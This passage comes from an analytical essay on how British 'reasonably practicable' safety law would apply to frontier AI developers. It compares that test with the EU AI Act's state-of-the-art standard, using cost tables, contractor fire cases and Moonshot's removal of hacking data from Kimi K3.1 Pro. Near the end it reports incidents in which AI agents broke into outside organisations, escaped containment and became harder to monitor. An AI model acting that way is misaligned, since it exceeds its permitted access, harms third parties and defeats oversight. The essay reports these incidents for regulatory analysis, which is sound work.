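| Late sales, and users' benefits also late | £82.5 million | £100 million | Yes |
| Late sales, and three months of users' benefits lost | £1,047.5 million | £100 million | No |
| Late sales, and three patients' lives added to the cost | £53.5 million | £100 million | Yes |
| Late sales, and three patients' lives taken off the safety benefit | £47.5 million | £40 million | No, but narrowly |

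Under HSE's rules, this developer can use only the first three rows, because the model is not yet in use and the patients' illnesses are not a risk that the delay creates. Within those rows, the result depends on whether the sales are delayed or lost. In this example, that matters more than whether users' benefits count, because including them does not change the result if they are only delayed.

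A developer that wanted to rely on the third row would have to prove that it could not recover the sales and explain why it had not begun testing sooner. If it had done two of the three months' work while preparing the model for release, the delay would have lasted one month and cost about £197 million, including the testing. The limit would be about £108 million. The cost would be less than twice the limit, which is too close for HSE to treat as compelling evidence that the delay was not reasonably practicable.

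## What does the duty require when harm passes through misusers or deployers?

The calculations so far attribute to the developer deaths that somebody else would cause. A chemical company chooses its own valves and trains its own staff, but much of the harm from a frontier model would occur only if a criminal misused it or a business deployed it carelessly.

HSE limits the duty in two ways. A duty holder has to consider only risks that it can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through how it runs its undertaking. It may also ignore hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, after allowing for foreseeable events *and behaviour*. Neither limit excludes harm done by other people. For example, a developer can influence whether its model answers a terrorist's questions, even though it can't control the terrorist. The most useful cases on these limits concern contractors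 who started fires.

### Two fires

At Austin Rover's car works in Cowley, waste paint and thinners drained from the paint booths into sumps below. A contractor, Westleyshire, cleaned the sumps at weekends, when the plant was idle and the ventilation was off. It had told its workers to use only the thinners it supplied, to stay out of a sump while anyone was cleaning the booth above, and to use approved safety lamps. Brooks (1994), in *Judicial Interpretations of General Duties of Care*, recounts that one weekend they broke all three rules. A worker named Mackie was cleaning a booth with thinners he found there. The thinners ran down into the sump where his colleague Eldridge was working with an unapproved lamp, and a flash fire killed Eldridge.

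A court convicted Westleyshire as the men's employer. The inspector also prosecuted Austin Rover under section 4 of the 1974 Act. That section requires anyone with some control over premises where other people's employees work to take the measures that are reasonable for a person in their position to make the premises safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The trial court convicted Austin Rover, the Divisional Court cleared it, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories* (1990).

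Lord Jauncey, whose reasons the majority adopted, imagined a warehouse owner who tells a tenant how much weight an upper floor can bear. If the tenant overloads it against instructions and without the owner's knowledge, the floor becomes unsafe, but prosecuting the owner would be unjust. The owner's duty depends on how much control they have, what use they should expect and what they know about the actual use. He held that the prosecution had to prove that Austin Rover could have foreseen the workers' disobedience, and it had not done so.

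Lord Goff reached the same result for different reasons. He treated foreseeability as part of the defence of reasonable practicability, which the accused must prove. The summary in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* quotes him as saying that the likelihood of the danger must be weighed against the means, including cost, of eliminating it. But he also thought the premises were safe for cleaning, given the instructions Westleyshire had issued.

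Brooks objects that people often ignore instructions for predictable reasons. At Austin Rover, for example, thinners were effectively "on tap" in the booths, and cleaning a booth and its sump together saved time. The objection matters for AI because nearly every developer has a usage policy that forbids dangerous requests. If a developer can foresee that some users will ignore the policy, the policy alone should not excuse the developer.

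Brooks also thinks prosecutors chose the wrong section, and that Austin Rover would probably have lost under section 3. In *Associated Octel* the prosecution did use section 3, over a similar fire, and won. According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1996), the contractor's employee was cleaning a tank with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. Octel required contractors to describe each job on a form, so that its engineers could consider the precautions before authorising the work. The prosecution produced evidence that Octel ran this system with little care. Octel had given the employee protective clothing and a face mask, but no special lamp, closed container or extractor for the fumes.

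Octel argued that it had no right to control how an independent contractor worked. Lord Hoffmann answered that section 3 made Octel responsible for its own conduct, not for the contractor's faults, and required it to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions would avoid the risk.

A developer could still quote Lord Jauncey's remark in *Austin Rover* that section 3 applies to someone able to exercise "complete control" over the matters it covers. No developer has complete control over its users. But Lord Jauncey also sat in *Octel*, where the Lords upheld the conviction of a company that lacked such control over its contractor. According to the Law Gazette, the Court of Appeal had said in that case that control was very relevant to whether an employer had taken reasonably practicable precautions. On this approach, limited control reduces what a company must do but does not remove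 its duty.

*Octel* does not make a developer responsible for everything its users do. The contractor in that case was repairing Octel's tank, whereas a criminal who misuses a model is not doing the developer's work. If section 3 covers developers at all, it covers only what they do themselves.

### What suppliers owe under section 6

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to companies whose products are used by others, as AI developers' products often are. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe when someone at work uses it. They must carry out the necessary tests and give buyers adequate information about the article's intended use and the conditions for safety. If a serious risk later comes to light, they must take reasonably practicable steps to update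 that information. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, eliminate or minimise them.

The section limits these duties to matters within the supplier's control. It also lets a supplier rely on someone else's tests where that is reasonable, and on a buyer's written undertaking to take specified steps that will make the article safe. The undertaking relieves the supplier only to the extent that the undertaking's terms make reasonable. For example, a hospital's promise to have a doctor check every dose a model recommends might relieve the supplier of much of its duty, but a promise to "use the model responsibly" specifies no steps.

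A supplier isn't responsible for dangers in situations that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But the supplier may still be responsible when a buyer ignores the instructions. The court must take the supplier's information and advice into account, so a clear warning helps the supplier, but it helps less if the supplier should have known that people would disregard it.

It is doubtful whether a model is an "article for use at work". The Act defines this as plant, including machinery, equipment and appliances, designed for use by people at work, even if not exclusively, and components of such plant. A model inside a factory robot could well be a component. A chat service is less certain, because an office worker may use it as equipment but receives only access over the internet, and a court might decide that Parliament meant physical things. Even if a model did qualify, section 6 covers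 only use by people at work, so it could apply when a nurse relies on a hospital's model but not when a terrorist uses the same model at home.

An importer of an article cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that a foreign company controlled the design. If models count as articles, and a court regarded downloading as importing, a British robot maker that downloaded a Chinese model and built it into its machines might therefore have to answer in Britain for the Chinese developer's choices.

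### What the developer still controls

A developer's control depends on how it releases the model and changes over time.

| Form of release | What it controls before release | What it controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chat service on its own servers | Training data, refusal training, testing, filters | Filters, monitoring, user accounts, updates, withdrawal |
| Access for businesses through an interface | The same, plus which safeguards customers can change | Customer checks, contract terms, monitoring, suspension |
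| Published weights | Training data, refusal training, testing, the decision to publish | Licence terms, warnings, later models |

Suppose the developer of a chat service expects criminals using the service to cause one death every ten years. A review team would cost £5 million a year and prevent three-quarters of this harm. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the duty requires the developer to spend at most £1.5 million a year on this reduction, so it need not hire the team. A year later, hundreds of accounts are asking for help with attacks on hospital computers, and the developer raises its estimate to two deaths a year. The most it can be required to spend is now £30 million a year, so it must hire the team.

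A developer would not reduce its duty by leaving its logs unread, because the test, as Brooks notes, is what a reasonable and prudent person in its position would have foreseen, not what it actually knew. The developer also has effective ways to respond to misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced help with hacking, and that outsiders can hardly reach the hacking abilities of some leading American models through public interfaces.

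Some businesses have good reasons to remove a model's safeguards through an interface. A security firm that tests a hospital's defences, for example, needs a model that will attack them. The developer can check who the customer is, limit the permission to that work and watch for other uses. If it lets any customer switch off a filter by ticking a box, its checks are as perfunctory as the prosecution said Octel's permits were.

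The developer could hardly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable, because *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) had already listed it among the dangers of offering Codex through an interface.

A customer may also break its promises. Suppose a company that runs a mental health app promises to keep a filter for users at risk of suicide, then removes it because it annoys other users. The developer is in the position of Lord Jauncey's warehouse owner as long as it neither knows nor ought to know about the removal. Once its monitoring shows that the filter has gone, it knows about the actual use and can suspend the customer, so it can no longer rely on the promise.

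People who download a model's published weights can run and modify the model (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The developer can't monitor them, block them or recall the files. A licence may forbid misuse, but a criminal will ignore it.

The developer has control until it publishes the weights, and under *Edwards* the weighing has to take place before the accident. This weakens any argument that later misuse is outside the developer's control. The developer must also justify giving up the power to correct mistakes. Its calculation should cover all the harm expected over the years in which people may use the model, because it can't add a filter later.

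Courts have convicted a company whose lack of precautions gave a stranger the opportunity to do harm. The National Archives' *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* describes a case in which an unknown person opened an unlocked tap and emptied a company's tank into a river. The company was guilty of causing pollution, which is a different offence from a breach of section 3, so the case is only an analogy. But a court applying the "reasonably practicable" test would also consider precautions such as a lock on the tap.

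The time between finishing a model and publishing its weights is therefore valuable. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined it. They found its hacking abilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A bad enough result would have left Moonshot up to eleven days to change its plans, which would no longer have been possible in August.

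### What Moonshot removed, and what it cost

Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company noticed that the model got better at hacking as training progressed, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

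It then measured the difference. In the test, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run arbitrary code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

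According to Moonshot's own figures, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* and by Maier, the removal doubled the model's failure rate in exploiting a flaw, from 9.5% to 19%. The British test needs this kind of comparison with and without a safeguard, but few developers publish one. The removal makes less difference when an attacker can choose between targets, which is often the case. If either of two flaws would do, and the model's chances with them are independent, its chance of exploiting at least one falls only from 99.1% to 96.4%. Someone with enough skill and computing power might also be able to train the missing material back in.

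The sacrifice is harder to determine. People who use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software lose some of the same ability, and that lost protection should be subtracted from the safety benefit. Moonshot reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version without the removal, so the removal's effect on ordinary programming is unclear.

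Moonshot argues in its defence that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison, because it uses Moonshot's internal test.

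The comparison is also one of marginal risk, and it omits an important difference in safeguards. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards, which testers switch off to measure the models' full ability. An attacker using a stronger closed model has to get past those safeguards, but one who downloads Kimi can use its full ability.

Under the British test, the question is what else Moonshot could reasonably have done. It could have removed more of the training data, but the model still solved 81% of the tasks, so much of its skill probably comes from general coding ability, and removing that would make the product worse. It could also have kept the model on its own servers, where it already offered access, and monitored its use, but it would have lost customers who want to run or modify the model themselves. Either sacrifice might be grossly disproportionate to the harm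 avoided, but Moonshot would have to show that, and being behind the frontier is not enough to show it.

### Duties on both developer and deployer

British safety law already places duties on several people for the same danger. Brooks traces this to the Robens committee, which recognised that workplace accidents seldom have a single cause and that everyone involved may share responsibility.

Overlapping duties make sense because each company knows and controls different things. In *Regina v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders Ltd* (1982), a contractor's worker left an oxygen hose in a badly ventilated part of a ship, and a fire in the oxygen-rich air killed eight men. The shipbuilder had a booklet about the danger but had not given it to contractors. According to isurv's *Regina v Swan Hunter Shipbuilders and telemeter installations*, the court held that passing on the information would have been reasonably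 practicable. Similarly, a developer may know from testing that its model gives wrong doses for small children, while only the hospital knows it is using the model on a children's ward. The developer has to warn the hospital, which then has to act on the warning.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison works best when model weights are stolen, since a developer should guard them much as a nuclear operator guards its fuel. It is weaker when a customer buys access lawfully and then misuses it, because the developer may have had no reason to suspect them.

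The main objection to shared duties is that each company can leave the problem to the other, and the gross disproportion test can make this look reasonable. Suppose a hospital's model would cause ten deaths a year through bad advice. A filter at the developer and a review by the hospital's staff would each catch 90% of the errors, and each would cost £30 million a year. If the developer assumes that the hospital will do the review, only one expected death a year remains, and the filter would prevent 0.9 of it. The spending limit for that reduction is £18 million, so the developer leaves the filter out. The hospital assumes that the developer will install the filter, makes the same calculation, and skips the review. Ten people a year then die, although both calculations were correct given their assumptions.

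HSE's rules largely prevent this, because they measure a safeguard against the present situation. While the hospital has no review, the developer must count all nine deaths that the filter would prevent, which gives a limit of £180 million. The same applies to the hospital while there is no filter. A prosecutor could therefore charge both. Neither could avoid liability by blaming the other, because the offence under section 3 is exposing people to a risk, and the prosecutor need not show whose failure killed a particular patient.

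Each company would still prefer the other to pay, because once either safeguard is in place, the other costs too much to be required. They can settle this with a contract under which the hospital undertakes in writing to do the review and the developer checks that it does. But the stronger company may use the contract to push the work onto the weaker one, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights says developers can do now. A regulator could reduce this problem by stating which safeguards are the developer's responsibility, such as those that need access to the model's training. A developer that publishes its model's weights often doesn't know who its deployers are, so it has no contract to check and little reason to assume that they will add their own safeguards.

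## How does the test differ from the European state-of-the-art standard?

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to reduce large-scale risks, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. The Act does not use the gross disproportion test. Under its accompanying code of practice, companies are judged against the state of the art, meaning the best methods currently available. A provider covered by the Act may therefore have to use the best method even where a British duty holder could leave it out because it costs far too much for the risk it removes.

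### What Article 55 and the code require

The Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers (roughly, developers) of models "with systemic risk". The definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and affects public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A manipulated election could count under this definition, but not under section 3 of the British Act.

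The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion calculations. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted that part of the code said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025. According to the text in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, providers must test their models using methods "reflecting the state of the art", "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep their models secure. The phrase "state of the art" applies only to the testing. The duty to mitigate has no qualification, so a provider that has halved a risk can't tell from the article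 alone whether it has done enough.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is meant to help with this. The European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, calls the code a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. But under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". HSE applies a similar rule to duty holders who depart from relevant good practice.

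In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its introductory recitals that appropriate measures will often require providers "to adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. Under the detailed commitments, a provider's tests, its methods of modelling and estimating risk, and its overall safety framework must all be at least state of the art, but its safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get round them. The code is therefore more explicit about how well a provider must measure a risk than about how much it must do to reduce it.

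A provider also has to find out what the state of the art is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the code, states that its authors do not believe it is state of the art. Frontier AI has little settled good practice, and a provider cannot get it by copying the code's structure.

However, the state of the art can change faster than good practice in the British sense, because a regulator doesn't have to accept a new method first. If one laboratory shows that a safeguard works, others may soon have to match it. That is useful in a fast-moving industry, but it could also produce the kind of ratchet that Fingleton criticised in nuclear power.

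### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the code, a provider that uses the best methods may release a model only if it also finds the remaining risk acceptable, by criteria that it has described and justified in its safety framework. For each main danger, the provider defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how these tiers keep each risk and the total risk acceptable.

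The provider must add a safety margin to allow for mistakes. Suppose its tests put a model just below the tier at which a model could guide a biology graduate through making a virus. The testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or users may later find a way to disable its safeguards. A provider with a sensible margin would treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it. The gross disproportion test alone could allow the release of a model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people. The code would forbid it unless the provider judged that risk acceptable.

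The weakness is that providers choose the criteria. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, and it lets providers give their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Providers must send the AI Office a detailed justification before putting the model on the market, so the strength of the limit depends on whether officials are able and willing to reject a poor justification. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves.

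### Where cost enters

The code says that assessing and reducing systemic risks should be "proportionate to the risks". It explains this mainly as requiring closer study and a fuller report for a more dangerous model. This resembles Lord Justice Tucker's half of the British test, but the commitments on safeguards contain nothing like Lord Justice Asquith's comparison between the risk and the sacrifice.

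Cost can still matter under the European standard. Small companies may comply in simpler ways and write less detailed reports. HSE ignores a firm's size when it decides which precautions are reasonably practicable, but the European concession is mostly about reporting. A provider could also argue that an extremely expensive safeguard is not "appropriate", and EU law's general principle of proportionality would support that argument. Nobody yet knows how far a court would accept it, and there is no figure like HSE's disproportion factor to guide the court.

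The code gives some weight to what users lose. It encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for example by reducing the danger from biological weapons without unduly limiting a model's usefulness for medical research. HSE's rules on what counts as a sacrifice mostly exclude such losses.

The code's security commitment is partly about protecting models from theft. Providers need not apply it to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The British test would often lead to the same result, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anybody can download. But the code compares models as a whole, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task. ALARP would require the developer of such a model to consider inexpensive measures to prevent theft.

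### One model under both standards

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses a model to kill 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year. The developer can install a simple filter or the most advanced one available. It can also hire staff to review suspicious conversations, which would halve whatever risk the filter leaves. In the table, the value of preventing a death is £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10.

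| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Risk removed | British spending limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | £4 million | 60% | £12 million | Yes |
| Simple filter and reviewers | £5 million | 80% | £16 million | Yes |
| Advanced filter | £60 million | 80% | £16 million | No |
| Advanced filter and reviewers | £61 million | 90% | £18 million | No |

Under the British test, the developer must choose the simple filter and the reviewers, because that combination leaves the least risk of any option within the limit. The developer can refuse the advanced filter, which costs almost forty times what it saves.

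The European standard is stricter on this point, since it would probably require the advanced filter. That filter is the best method available, and the simple one does not conclusively rule out the risk.

The British test is stricter than the code about hiring extra reviewers. With the advanced filter in place, the yearly chance of an attack falls to 1 in 50,000. If that is acceptable under the provider's own criteria, with a suitable margin, the code does not clearly require anything more. Extra reviewers would be more of an ordinary method rather than a more advanced one. But they would prevent another 0.1 deaths a year, which justifies spending up to £2 million under the British test, and they cost £1 million. A British developer that already had the advanced filter would therefore have to hire them.

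In this example, the cheapest way to comply with each standard leaves the same risk, but the European way costs twelve times as much. The provider might be able to avoid the extra cost, because under the code, showing equal or better safety through more efficient means should count as advancing the state of the art. The provider could therefore propose the simple filter and the reviewers instead, but it would have to demonstrate that they work as well as the advanced filter, which is hard when estimates of the risk are so uncertain.

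The standards also differ when the best available method is poor. Suppose the best test for hidden aims in an AI model finds them only half the time, and nothing better is reasonably practicable. A developer that runs the test and takes every other reasonably practicable precaution meets the British duty, unless the law also sets a tolerability limit. A European provider that runs the same test meets the state of the art for testing, but it still has to justify the risk that the test missed something.

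### "Technically feasible" and "as far as possible"

The AI Act uses different wording for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Article 9 will require providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible" through adequate design and development, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

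Read literally, Article 9 makes cost irrelevant to the design. Similar wording could require the owner of the metal press to rebuild the whole production line for £400,000. The House of Lords refused to read the British duty that way in *Marshall v Gotham*. Under Article 9, a provider could still argue that the word "adequate" lets it avoid absurdly expensive designs.

European medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2017 regulation defines this as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Suppose a thicker case would make a heart implant less likely to fail but leave room for only a small battery, so patients would need more operations to replace it. Under this definition, the manufacturer could reject the thicker case because of those extra operations, but not merely because each case costs £50 more.

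The medical rule is almost the reverse of HSE's approach to sacrifice. If it applied to a delayed AI model, the developer's lost sales would not count, but the loss to patients the model might have helped would. The comparison is imperfect because a patient with an implant usually gets both its benefits and its risks, whereas an AI model may help one person and endanger another.

The European directive on major chemical accidents requires operators to take "all necessary measures" to prevent them and limit their consequences. The phrase doesn't mention cost, but HSE reads it as equivalent to ALARP. This reading has some logic, because a duty to limit the consequences of accidents assumes that some will still happen, so "all necessary measures" can't mean every measure that would reduce the risk. Wording alone is therefore a poor basis for judging a standard, because an enforcer can read a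 cost test into a duty that doesn't mention one.

The table compares the standards as written. Chemical hazards are not listed separately, since HSE applies ALARP to them.

| | British test | Article 55 and the code | Article 9 | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | What is reasonably practicable | State of the art, plus an acceptable risk | What is technically feasible, plus an acceptable risk | As far as possible |
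| Role of cost | Excuses a measure if grossly disproportionate | No stated test, but measures must be "appropriate" | None stated | None stated |
| Who proves | The duty holder, in court | The provider justifies the risk to the AI Office; the Commission must find a breach before fining it | The provider documents its compliance | The manufacturer documents its compliance |
| Best method is poor | May proceed, unless the risk exceeds a tolerability limit | May proceed only if the provider can justify the remaining risk | Remaining risk must still be acceptable | Benefits must still outweigh the remaining risk |
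| Best method is very expensive | May leave it out if the cost is grossly disproportionate | Probably has to use it, or show that another method is as good | Has to use it, on a literal reading | Has to use it, unless it worsens the balance of benefit and risk |

### The Commission's case against the British test

The European Commission once challenged the British wording as too weak. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of their workers. As HSE explains, the directive does not say "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in 2005 the Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice because section 2(1) of the 1974 Act does. Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation on health and safety* (2007) reports the complaint that British law gave employers an "escape clause".

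The Court dismissed *Commission v United Kingdom* on 14 June 2007. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the Court held that the directive sets a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, and does not require employers to be liable when they are not at fault. The Commission had therefore not shown that Britain was in breach.

HSE's announcement of the result, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), overstated the ruling. The Court found that the Commission had not proved its case. It did not approve the gross disproportion test or decide whether an employer may leave out a technically possible precaution just because of what it costs.

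Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the Court, was less comfortable with the British defence. *Being reasonable*, an article by the lawyer McDonald written after the judgment, describes the Commission's argument as too unclear and too poorly supported to succeed. But McDonald warned that the matter might not be over, because Mengozzi had agreed that the case should fail while objecting to defences that rest on more than technical grounds. Article 9 of the AI Act now draws a similar line, since it refers to technical feasibility and does not mention expense.

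Britain has since left the EU, so the Court is unlikely to settle the question for British employers. Its judgment is also little help to an AI provider that wants to know whether it can refuse a safeguard on grounds of cost, because the case concerned a different law and the Court avoided the point.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £300 million, five times the yearly cost of the advanced filter in the example. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July. The drafters of the code had supported a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's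 safety unit.

The Commission first used its powers that August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later said the first requests had covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

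The most important requests concern the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

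On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not yet ruled publicly on what the state of the art requires.

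Any investigation may depend first on whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it refers to systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The code also covers a model's whole life, including before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

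Section 3 of the British Act would apply to testing done in Britain, but probably not to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The AI Act clearly covers harm to public security, but may not apply to the stage of development at which that break-in occurred.
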